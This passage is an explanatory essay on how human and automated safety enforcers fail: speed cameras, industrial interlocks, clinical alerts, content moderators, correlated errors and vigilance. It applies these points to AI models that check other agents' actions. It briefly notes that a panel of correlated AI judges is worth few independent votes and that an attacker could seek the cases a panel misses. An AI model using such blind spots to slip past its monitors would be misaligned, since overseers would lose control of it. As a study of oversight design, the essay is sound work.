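# How Human and Automated Safety Enforcers Fail Differently, and What This Means for AI Oversight

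## Human and automated enforcers, and how their errors are measured

An enforcer is a person or device that checks conduct against a safety rule and then blocks, penalises or warns. Police officers and speed cameras enforce speed limits, and plant operators and industrial interlocks enforce limits on tank pressure. Clinicians and clinical alerts enforce rules about which drugs a doctor may prescribe together, and content moderators and screening software enforce rules about what people may post on social media.

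Counting mistakes is a natural and useful way to compare human and automated safety enforcers, but a count doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed or whether anyone notices them. One enforcer may make a hundred mistakes scattered over a year, while another makes a hundred in an afternoon, all on one kind of case and all undetected. This difference now matters for AI too, because some developers use an AI model as a permission checker, which approves or blocks another AI agent's proposed actions in place of a human user.

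### How four enforcers work

New York City runs the largest speed-camera programme in the United States, with more than 2,200 cameras near schools. Radar measures each vehicle's speed, and the camera photographs any vehicle travelling more than 10 miles per hour over the limit, according to the city transportation department's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024). People then review the photographs. A contractor, Verra, first discards photographs of fire engines, unreadable plates and the like, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* (2024). A city technician checks the rest. If the technician agrees that the vehicle was speeding, the city sends a $50 notice to the registered owner, who can pay it or contest it before an administrative law judge.

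An interlock stops a machine or process before it becomes dangerous. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides such a system into three parts: a sensor, a logic solver (a controller that compares the sensor's reading with a set limit) and a final element, such as a valve. When the pressure in a tank passes the limit, the logic solver switches off a signal and the valve closes without anyone's approval. But engineers still choose the limit, technicians test the parts, and control-room operators disable the shutdown during some tests so that production can continue.

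The software that doctors use to order drugs checks each order against stored rules about doses and drug interactions, and shows a warning, called a clinical alert, when an order breaks one. The doctor then changes the order or makes an override, which is a decision to dismiss or bypass a warning or block. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that clinicians override the vast majority of these warnings, even ones labelled critical.

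On Facebook and Instagram, a model called a classifier first estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. A separate system then uses the estimate to decide whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta's *Detecting violations* puts the number of reviewers at more than 15,000. Users can appeal when a post is removed, and the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, forbids platforms to decide such complaints solely by automated means. Meta is moving in phases towards what it calls AI-first enforcement, but its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will still make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account.

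So hardly any enforcer is purely human or purely automated. Most are chains of people and machines, and they differ in where the people come in. This matters most while the harm can still be prevented. At that point, an interlock acts by itself, while a clinical alert only warns a person. A speed camera does neither, because the car has gone by the time anyone looks at the photograph. The city relies on the fine to slow the driver down on the next trip. A single tank can have both an alarm and an automatic shutdown. In Lundteigen's example, a reading above the "high" mark sounds an alarm, which gives an operator time to step in, and a reading above the "high high" mark shuts the process down.

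A device that only warns can work perfectly and still not prevent an accident, because the person is busy or has stopped believing the warnings. People can also trust a device too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A device that acts alone avoids both problems, but it removes the person who might have noticed that it was wrong. That can be dangerous. Lundteigen points out that an airbag that goes off during normal driving can make the driver lose control.

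### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Enforcers make two basic kinds of error. A miss is a violation or danger that the enforcer lets through, and the miss rate is the share of all violations missed. A false alarm is a block, penalty or warning where there was no violation, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Interlock engineers call a needless shutdown a spurious trip, and they set a maximum "probability of failure on demand", which is a miss rate. The loosest of the four standard grades allows a shutdown function to fail just under one time in ten when it is needed, and the strictest allows fewer than one failure in ten thousand.

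Most enforcers act when some quantity (a speed, a pressure, a classifier's estimate) passes a threshold. The scores of violations and harmless cases overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. Meta gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health. A screenshot of the image adds a menu bar along the top but is just as false, while another copy has two words changed that make the headline true. Software that measures resemblance rates all three images as nearly the same. A threshold low enough to catch the screenshot also removes the true headline, and raising it to spare the true headline lets the screenshot through. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the miss rate, and lowering it does the opposite.

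According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. In early 2025 it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, among other steps, and by its own figures halved enforcement mistakes in the United States within a quarter. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributes this rise partly to more sharing of such content and partly to the effort to make fewer mistakes. These figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because Meta also switched off some faulty systems and gave some classifiers additional signals. Better information can lower both error rates at once, which changing a threshold cannot do.

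The threshold depends a good deal on who bears the consequences of each kind of error. AHRQ notes that software developers have been reluctant to remove clinical alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed after a warning is removed. Doctors then have to click through the surplus warnings. Interlock engineers also err on the side of caution, but they do so openly. They design many devices to be fail-safe, so that a loss of power or of a sensor signal puts the device into its safe state, and they accept some needless shutdowns.

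The speed camera leans towards leniency, and it also shows that a miss rate means little unless the rule is stated. A car doing 34 in a 25 mile-per-hour zone is breaking the speed limit but gets no notice. This counts as a miss under the speed limit but not under the camera law, which allows a fine only when a car is more than 10 miles per hour over the limit.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of an enforcer's flags that are correct depends on its two error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of checked cases that are real violations.

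Suppose a checker examines 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 90 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 9 dangerous actions and about 100 of the 9,990 safe ones. Roughly eleven out of twelve flags are false, even though the checker's rates make it sound accurate.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous instead, the same checker catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 90 safe ones, so 91 percent of its flags are right. An enforcer that does well in a test full of violations can therefore be a nuisance in ordinary use, where violations are rare.

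A higher threshold would reduce false flags. Suppose it cuts them from 100 to 10, but the checker now catches only 6 of the 10 dangerous actions. The reader then has 16 flags to look at instead of 109, and 4 dangerous actions get through instead of 1. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a dangerous action does and on whether anyone was really reading all 109 flags.

The same arithmetic explains how a company can publish two very different error figures that are both correct. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta estimates that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that wrong removals made up less than one in a thousand of all the content people produced. The first figure is the one needed to decide whether to trust a removal, while the second better indicates the risk to an ordinary post.

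### Five questions about any enforcer

An enforcer's error profile consists of its miss and false-alarm rates, how much it differs from other enforcers of the same kind, whether their errors coincide, whether the errors change over time, and how they are discovered and by whom.

Measuring how often an enforcer errs requires knowing the right answers, which usually come from another fallible enforcer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes the rise to a change in reviewer training, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples behind the statistic. Misses are especially hard to count when violations are rare. In the example of the 10,000 actions, the checker passed about 9,900, including the one dangerous action it missed. An auditor who rechecked 500 of those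 at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it.

An average can also hide how much enforcers differ. Ten inspectors who each miss one violation in ten have the same average miss rate as nine who miss none and one who misses all of them. The first group all need retraining, while in the second only one inspector does. An offender who knows the inspectors' schedule can also evade the second group by waiting for the one who misses everything. Copies of one piece of software should differ far less from each other than people do, which makes them fairer in one respect but also means that they share the same weaknesses.

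Correlated failures are errors that occur on the same cases, or at the same time, more often than they would by chance. Late in 2025, a single bug more than doubled the number of false positives in Meta's enforcement for what Meta calls a very brief period. Thousands of human moderators would be unlikely to all get worse on the same day unless someone had sent them the same bad instruction. A common-cause failure is a correlated failure in which one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Lundteigen gives the example of a plant that runs its process shutdown, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas detection on one logic solver, and loses all three when the solver fails. For the same reason, a second checker adds little if it misses what the first one misses.

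An enforcer's errors can change over time because the conditions around it change. Silent drift is a growing mismatch, with no signal, between a fixed rule or model and the world it is applied to. New York's cameras are a near example. When the programme began, reviewers rejected about 10 percent of the recorded events. By 2023 they were rejecting 45 percent, and NYC DOT attributes 65 percent of those rejections to fake, covered or missing licence plates, which amounts to nearly three in ten recorded events. The radar worked as well as before, but drivers had learned how to beat the cameras. This drift wasn't strictly silent, because the rejections showed up in the statistics. The New York City Comptroller's audit includes a purer case. The cameras had begun running around the clock in August 2022, but in a sample from that November and December the auditors found an event that Verra had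 rejected for falling outside the old hours of 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

Human enforcement also changes over time. City police wrote 39 percent fewer speeding summonses than in 2019, although deaths in speeding crashes nearly doubled between 2018–2019 and 2020–2021. People who get many warnings that need no action are prone to alarm fatigue, which means they respond less to warnings. Alarm fatigue is hard to measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. The override rate is not a good measure either, because a doctor who dismisses an irrelevant alert has made the right decision. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which would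 at least distinguish fatigued doctors from those who are right to dismiss alerts.

Who finds out about an error depends heavily on the kind of error. A false alarm usually affects someone with a reason to complain, but complaints are a poor measure of how many false alarms occur. In 2023 owners contested 2.8 percent of New York's speed-camera notices, and judges found 14 percent of those who had a hearing not guilty. NYC DOT calculates from this that 99.7 percent of all notices ended in guilt, but that figure includes everyone who paid without a challenge, and some people will pay $50 to avoid disputing a notice they think is wrong. The 14 percent is surely too high as an overall error rate, since the owners with the best defences are the most likely to contest. The true rate lies somewhere between 0.3 and 14 percent. California's camera law also relies on the owner to challenge a mistaken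 notice. In FindLaw's copy of the statute, the notice, photograph and registration record are together enough to establish the violation unless the owner rebuts it.

Misses have no such complainant. They can also come from a silent failure, in which the enforcer gives no sign that it has stopped working. A spurious trip is noticed within seconds because it stops the plant, but a shutdown valve that has stuck open looks like a working one until a test or an emergency. Lundteigen notes that many dangerous faults cannot be detected in normal operation, which is why plants have to test on a schedule. New York had no equivalent test for its cameras' misses. City technicians rechecked every event that Verra accepted and none that it rejected. The New York City Comptroller's auditors looked at 195 rejected events and found 12 that Verra had rejected wrongly and 11 more where it had no evidence to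 support the rejection. Verra kept the images for only 45 days, so nobody could check older rejections.

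## Reliability theory: shared faults, hidden faults and second checkers

Suppose 100 police officers each judge one car, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of getting it wrong. Another 100 cars are judged by 100 cameras that all use the same rule, and there is a 1 percent chance that the rule is wrong for every car. Both groups average one mistake per hundred cars. But the officers make three mistakes or fewer about 98 percent of the time, and their chance of making ten or more is about one in 13 million. The cameras make no mistakes 99 percent of the time and a hundred mistakes the other 1 percent.

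How much it matters that errors happen at the same time depends on the harm. If each mistake is a $50 fine that the city refunds, a hundred at once cost about as much as a hundred spread over years. But a hospital that can cope with one wrongly blocked drug order can't cope with every order being blocked on the same morning. One advantage of a shared rule is that anyone who finds the fault in one camera has found it in all of them. But because the cameras share the rule, getting the same result from 100 of them is no evidence that the result is right.

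### Hidden faults and the test interval

An interlock can fail silently, so reliability engineers use a simple formula to calculate the chance that it will be broken when it is needed.

Suppose a device breaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every τ hours and repair any fault at once. Just after a test, the chance that the device is broken is zero. After t hours it is about λt, as long as that number is small. The chance therefore climbs in a straight line to λτ just before the next test, and its average over the whole interval is half of that:

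average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

A device with a failure rate of 0.000001 per hour fails about once in 114 years. If it is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failure is 0.0044, or about 1 in 230. With a monthly test the probability would be about 0.0004, and with a test every ten years about 0.04. Frequent testing can therefore make a mediocre device better than a very good one that nobody tests.

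Some devices also check themselves automatically. The faults that self-checks miss typically show up in a functional test or when a real demand arrives, according to *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015). A real demand is the emergency that the interlock was there to stop, so only testing can find these faults in time.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. If technicians test the sensor and the controller but never close the valve, a fault in the valve can stay hidden through every test. Similarly, when New York's contractor wrongly rejected speed-camera events, the errors went undetected until the audit.

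### Two devices, one cause

One remedy is to install a second device, so that either one can stop the process. If the two break independently and technicians test both on the same day, the probability that both are broken is about 0.000026. This is higher than 0.0044 squared, or 0.000019, because both devices are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test. (Averaging the square of λt gives λ²τ²/3, while squaring the average gives only λ²τ²/4.) If the technicians tested the devices six months apart, the probability would fall to about 0.000016, because whenever one device was due for a test, the other would have had one more recently.

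Real devices also break for shared reasons. They may come from the same factory or corrode in the same salt air, or one technician may make the same mistake on both. Engineers allow for this with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a device's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its twin. They split the failure rate into an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a common part, βλ. In the simplest version of the model, the common part disables every device at once, so the pair fails with a probability of about

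((1−β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With a beta factor of 5 percent, the independent part contributes 0.000023 and the common part 0.00022. The total is about 0.00024, roughly nine times what it would be if the faults were independent. The table shows how an engineer could reduce it.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One device, yearly test | 0.0044 |
| Two devices, yearly test, fully independent | 0.000026 |
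| Two devices, yearly test, β = 5% | 0.00024 |
| Three devices, yearly test, β = 5% | 0.00022 |
| Two devices, six-monthly test, β = 5% | 0.00012 |

The second device is worth having, since it cuts the risk by a factor of 18. The third adds little, because nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from causes that would disable it too. Testing twice as often would reduce the risk far more than adding a third device. These results depend on the value of β, and the failure records that Hauge and colleagues reviewed suggest that 5 percent is too low.

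### Why separately written programs fail together

Software doesn't wear out, so a fault in a program is there from the first day. Two copies of the program will fail on the same inputs, so a backup copy gives no protection against the fault. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes. Several teams write the same program independently from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output.

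Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this hope fails even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two separately written programs then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

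(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value that independence would give. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. The same arithmetic applies to two devices tested on the same day, with hard inputs in place of the days before a test.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses a small example to show how large the second term can be. A program faces five possible inputs. One makes up 99 percent of the traffic, and every version handles it. The other four are rare, and between 10 and 70 percent of versions fail on each. A version chosen at random fails 0.58 percent of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail about 0.003 percent of the time, but they both fail 0.37 percent of the time, 110 times as often.

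So a second version fails on 0.58 percent of all inputs but on 64 percent of the inputs where the first failed. Anyone adding a second checker should likewise want to know its miss rate on the cases the first checker missed, which can be high even when its overall miss rate is very low.

Voting has the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which the average version fails once in 5,000 inputs and the designer wants the majority to fail less than once in a billion. Five versions are enough if they fail independently, but it takes seventeen if some inputs are harder than others. Extra versions can even do harm. If 60 percent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

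Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so what is hard for one team may be easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. When it is, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose violations come in two equally common kinds. Checker A misses 19 percent of the first kind and 1 percent of the second, and checker B does the reverse. Each misses 10 percent overall. Two separately built checkers of type A would together miss 1.8 percent of violations, compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent. A and B together would miss 0.19 percent.

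This is the best theoretical argument for pairing a person with a machine, or two very different machines. But it works only if their weaknesses differ in this way, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that assumption in advance for a real system. They also point out that the more unusual method may be so much worse that the mixed pair performs worse than two programs written by the better method.

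A second checker that can block on its own also adds false alarms. If two independent checkers each flag 1 percent of harmless cases, together they flag almost 2 percent. If they make the same mistakes, the figure stays near 1 percent, but then the second checker catches hardly anything the first one misses.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The theory predicts that separate programs will fail together, but not how often. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests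 before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

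Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so distance did not prevent them.

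The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students. In passages that Knight and Leveson (1990) quote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Avizienis blames a "casual programming process" and conjectures that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. The critics also objected that the programs were small and inadequately tested, and they cited a later UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

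Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, though they conceded that one comparison might be unfair because its test inputs may have been unusually hard. Their better point was that the later UCLA experiment counted identical faults, but voting breaks down when programs fail on the same input, which two quite different faults can cause. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs. Its team included one of the critics, and it also found that failures were not independent.

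Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. The critics were right that a student exercise can't show how strong the dependence would be in an aircraft, but Knight and Leveson had never said it could. Tidier procedures also seem unlikely to have helped much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would not do much to prevent the shared ones.

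In the experiment, groups of three programs that voted failed on average less than a tenth as often as single programs, so the common claim that it proves N-version programming doesn't work is a misreading. Littlewood and colleagues add that some of these groups were still less reliable than some of the single programs. A second or third version therefore usually helps, but by much less than it would if versions failed independently, and sometimes a designer would do better to find and use the best single version.

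Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They kept 48 programs, in three programming languages, and found 429 inputs on which two or more failed together, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had the same error in geometry. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because a single bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Voting corrects the errors of one bad judge much better than it corrects a mistake that most of the judges make.

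### How many votes a panel is worth

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is the classic argument for asking more than one judge. If each judge is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, a panel of three is right 78 percent of the time and a panel of nine is right 90 percent of the time.

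The theorem needs independence, and a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish gives a rough idea of how much independence a panel has. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r between each pair, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k−1)r)

The formula is derived from the variance of the panel's average error. Correlated errors don't cancel out as independent ones do, so the average of nine correlated judges may vary as much as the average of two independent ones. The number of effective votes falls from the full size of the panel when r is 0 to one when r is 1, so the 100 officers at the start of this section had 100 effective votes and the 100 cameras had one.

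In between, the number falls quickly. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth five votes, and with a correlation of 0.4 only about two. Adding judges doesn't help for long, because the total can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges are worth less than two and a half votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine AI models and found that they were worth about two votes.

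The formula treats every pair of judges as about equally correlated, so it can mislead if a panel contains eight near-copies and one real outsider. It also measures how steady the panel's average is, not how often the majority is right. A panel could have a fairly high number of effective votes and still be wrong nearly every time on one kind of case, which an attacker would look for, much as most programmers get the same input wrong in Eckhardt and Lee's example.

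### People as components

Risk analysts also include human error in these calculations. The best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), grew out of work on nuclear plants. The analyst breaks a job into steps, such as noticing an alarm, working out what it means and closing the right valve, and takes a basic error probability for each step from a handbook. The analyst then adjusts each probability for stress, time pressure, training and the layout of the controls, and combines the results. For example, if the basic probability of skipping a step were 0.003 and the analyst multiplied it by five for an emergency, the adjusted probability would be 0.015. Much of the final figure depends on expert judgement, even though it looks precise.

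Analysts in the process industries commonly assume that an operator will fail to deal with an alarm about one time in ten, which is more than twenty times the failure rate of the interlock with the yearly test. The operator has to notice the alarm among others, believe it, diagnose the problem and act in time, and can fail at any of these steps. Buying a better alarm hardly reduces the risk, because if the alarm itself fails one time in 250, nearly all the risk still comes from the operator's response.

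Even so, an operator who fails one time in ten is valuable if the failure is independent of the interlock's. The probability that both fail would then be about 0.00044. But suppose that the alarm and the interlock read the same level sensor, and that the sensor causes a quarter of the interlock's failures. A stuck sensor then disables both the alarm and the shutdown, and the probability that both protections fail rises to about 0.0014, roughly three times as high.

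Two people can also fail together. They may have learned from the same manual or be equally tired at the end of the same shift, or the second may see the first one's signature and look less carefully. THERP models this with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Suppose a second checker would miss 1 percent of errors if working alone. If the first checker has already missed an error, THERP estimates the second's chance of missing it too at about 6 percent under low dependence, 15 percent under moderate dependence and 50 percent under high dependence. Here too the analyst chooses the level by judgement, based on factors such as whether the two people work side by side and how soon one check follows the other.

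The example of the 100 officers was therefore too favorable to people. Officers who trained at the same academy and follow the same memo will share some mistakes, so the correlation between their mistakes will be above zero. It is probably well below that of 100 identical cameras, but no formula gives the difference.

### Numbers that have to come from measurement

The theory shows which quantities matter, but the values of failure rates, beta factors and correlations have to come from records or experiments. Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) is even harder to obtain, because estimating it would require many separately written programs for the same job. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), who maintain a widely used Norwegian method for these calculations, describe its results in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* as a basis for comparing designs rather than as true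 values.

Measuring reliability can be slow. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. For one in 10,000, the tester must see about 46,000. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability designers want for aircraft controls, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

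A long test is feasible for a machine enforcer when the target is more modest. Engineers completed one for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Nobody can put a control-room operator through 46,000 simulated emergencies, and an operator who faced one every few minutes would be much more alert than one who had waited years for the first.

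## Laboratory experiments on people who watch for rare dangers

People watching for danger get tired, bored or used to seeing nothing, and psychologists have been measuring the effects since the Second World War. A speed camera doesn't have these problems, so it measures the thousandth car of the day in the same way as the first.

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth's clock test reproduced the dullest part of the operators' job. People watched a pointer move round a clock-like face in regular steps and had to report the rare jumps of two steps at once. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long.

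After the first half hour they caught clearly fewer of the double jumps, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) history of this research. Urging people to pay attention made no difference, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or news of how well they were doing could reduce the decline or remove it. In a later experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second pause every five minutes also greatly reduced it.

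Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a target from a non-target, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they may see as well as before but want more evidence before they report anything, which is a higher threshold. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold had moved, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. One proposed explanation was that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, but in 1965 Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and still found no loss. A third possibility is that people look away or daydream part of the time. Klein and Feltmate point out that a period with no responses would look in the data like both a higher threshold and a loss of sensitivity.

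Supervisors need to know why watchers miss dangers. If watchers have raised their threshold for reporting, a supervisor can ask them to report doubtful cases too and accept more false alarms, but this won't help if they aren't looking.

It is also unclear which real jobs the clock test resembles. Targets in these tests appear only briefly, whereas airport screeners and radiologists look at an image that stays in view until they choose to move on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). The test is therefore a better guide to people who watch a radar screen or live video than to people who check photographs, such as the reviewers of New York's speed-camera images.

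### Why people miss rare targets

People who check still images have a different problem. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures somewhat like the X-rays that baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. These figures come from *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, in which Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with changes.

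Part of the explanation is that searchers require stronger evidence when targets are rare, which is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a certain dark shape appears nine times as often in bags with a weapon as in bags without one. If half of all bags contain a weapon, a bag with the shape has a 90 percent chance of containing one. If one bag in a hundred does, the chance is only about 8 percent. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should call the shape a weapon in the first case and ignore it in the second. But an airport wants screeners to miss hardly any weapons, even if they are right less often overall, and it will accept many needless searches in return.

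*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports the general finding that false alarms fall as misses rise, as they should if the threshold moves. The shift also works in reverse. In an experiment whose abstract Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, 98 percent of the simulated bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms. They did not answer "yes" any faster, so haste can't explain those false alarms.

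Haste still explains some of the misses. People who see one empty picture after another stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking studies show that they look at fewer of the objects in each picture. *Errors in visual search*, by Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, reports that both the early stopping and the higher threshold contribute to the misses.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected a simpler explanation, that people often noticed the target just after pressing the "no" key. They had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31 percent when 2 percent of them did. Those with the key missed 4 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

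Fleck and Mitroff go too far in concluding that the chance to correct an answer removes the effect of rarity. The correction key clearly removed most of the extra misses, but the miss rate still more than doubled, and a group of ten people with 20 rare targets each is too small to show that this was chance. Correction also helps only if the person can go back. A screener can reverse the conveyor belt, but a programmer who has just let an AI agent delete a folder may not be able to undo it.

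Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven other remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. It gave people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

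Trained staff show the effect too. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, in Scientific American, describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, expert mammogram readers missed 30 percent of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. The setting also changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect. They suggest that radiologists avoid the effect because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on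 an image, while their own volunteers took less than three. The later mammogram results make that explanation look too optimistic.

The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An inspector could therefore have a good overall record and still miss most violations of an unusual kind, and a test of only common violations would not reveal this.

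How much a second look helps depends on why the person missed the target the first time. Li and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice, without telling them how they had done on each one. When the letters were clear, students who missed a T the first time were no more likely to miss it the second time. When the letters were faint and on a mottled background, some of the misses repeated, especially for the faintest targets. If a person misses 10 percent of targets at random, a second look cuts that to 1 percent, but it helps little with a target the person can hardly see. Eckhardt and Lee found the same problem across separately written programs, whereas here it arises within one person.

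### Responding to unreliable alarms

An alarm can relieve people of watching for violations. But when violations are rare, most alarms are false, and people have to decide which ones to believe.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were true. The other 10 percent responded to nearly all or nearly none.

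This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75 percent of the time. A person who responds to a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and ignores a quarter of the real emergencies.

In the first experiment of *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The groups differed only in how often containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10 to 90 percent. By the second half of the experiment, students in the 10 percent group responded to about one alarm in six,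 while those in the 70 and 90 percent groups responded to almost all of them. Operators could therefore end up ignoring alarms because their plant makes fewer faulty containers, even if the alarm is as accurate as before.

The group averages looked much like probability matching, but individual students behaved very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was rational in this experiment because students lost the same two points for missing a fault as for responding needlessly, and it left them more time for the other task. In a real plant, missing a fault may be far worse than responding needlessly.

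In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let people check an alarm against other data before responding, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This held even when the check took more work, but people ignored more alarms when their workload was heavier. Operators who can see why an alarm went off, and have time to look, are therefore much less likely to dismiss a true alarm.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) directly compared an alarm that goes off falsely with one that misses failures, a choice designers may have to make. Thirty-two students tried to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Eight had no alarm, and eight had a perfect one. Another eight had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last eight had an alarm that never went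 off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

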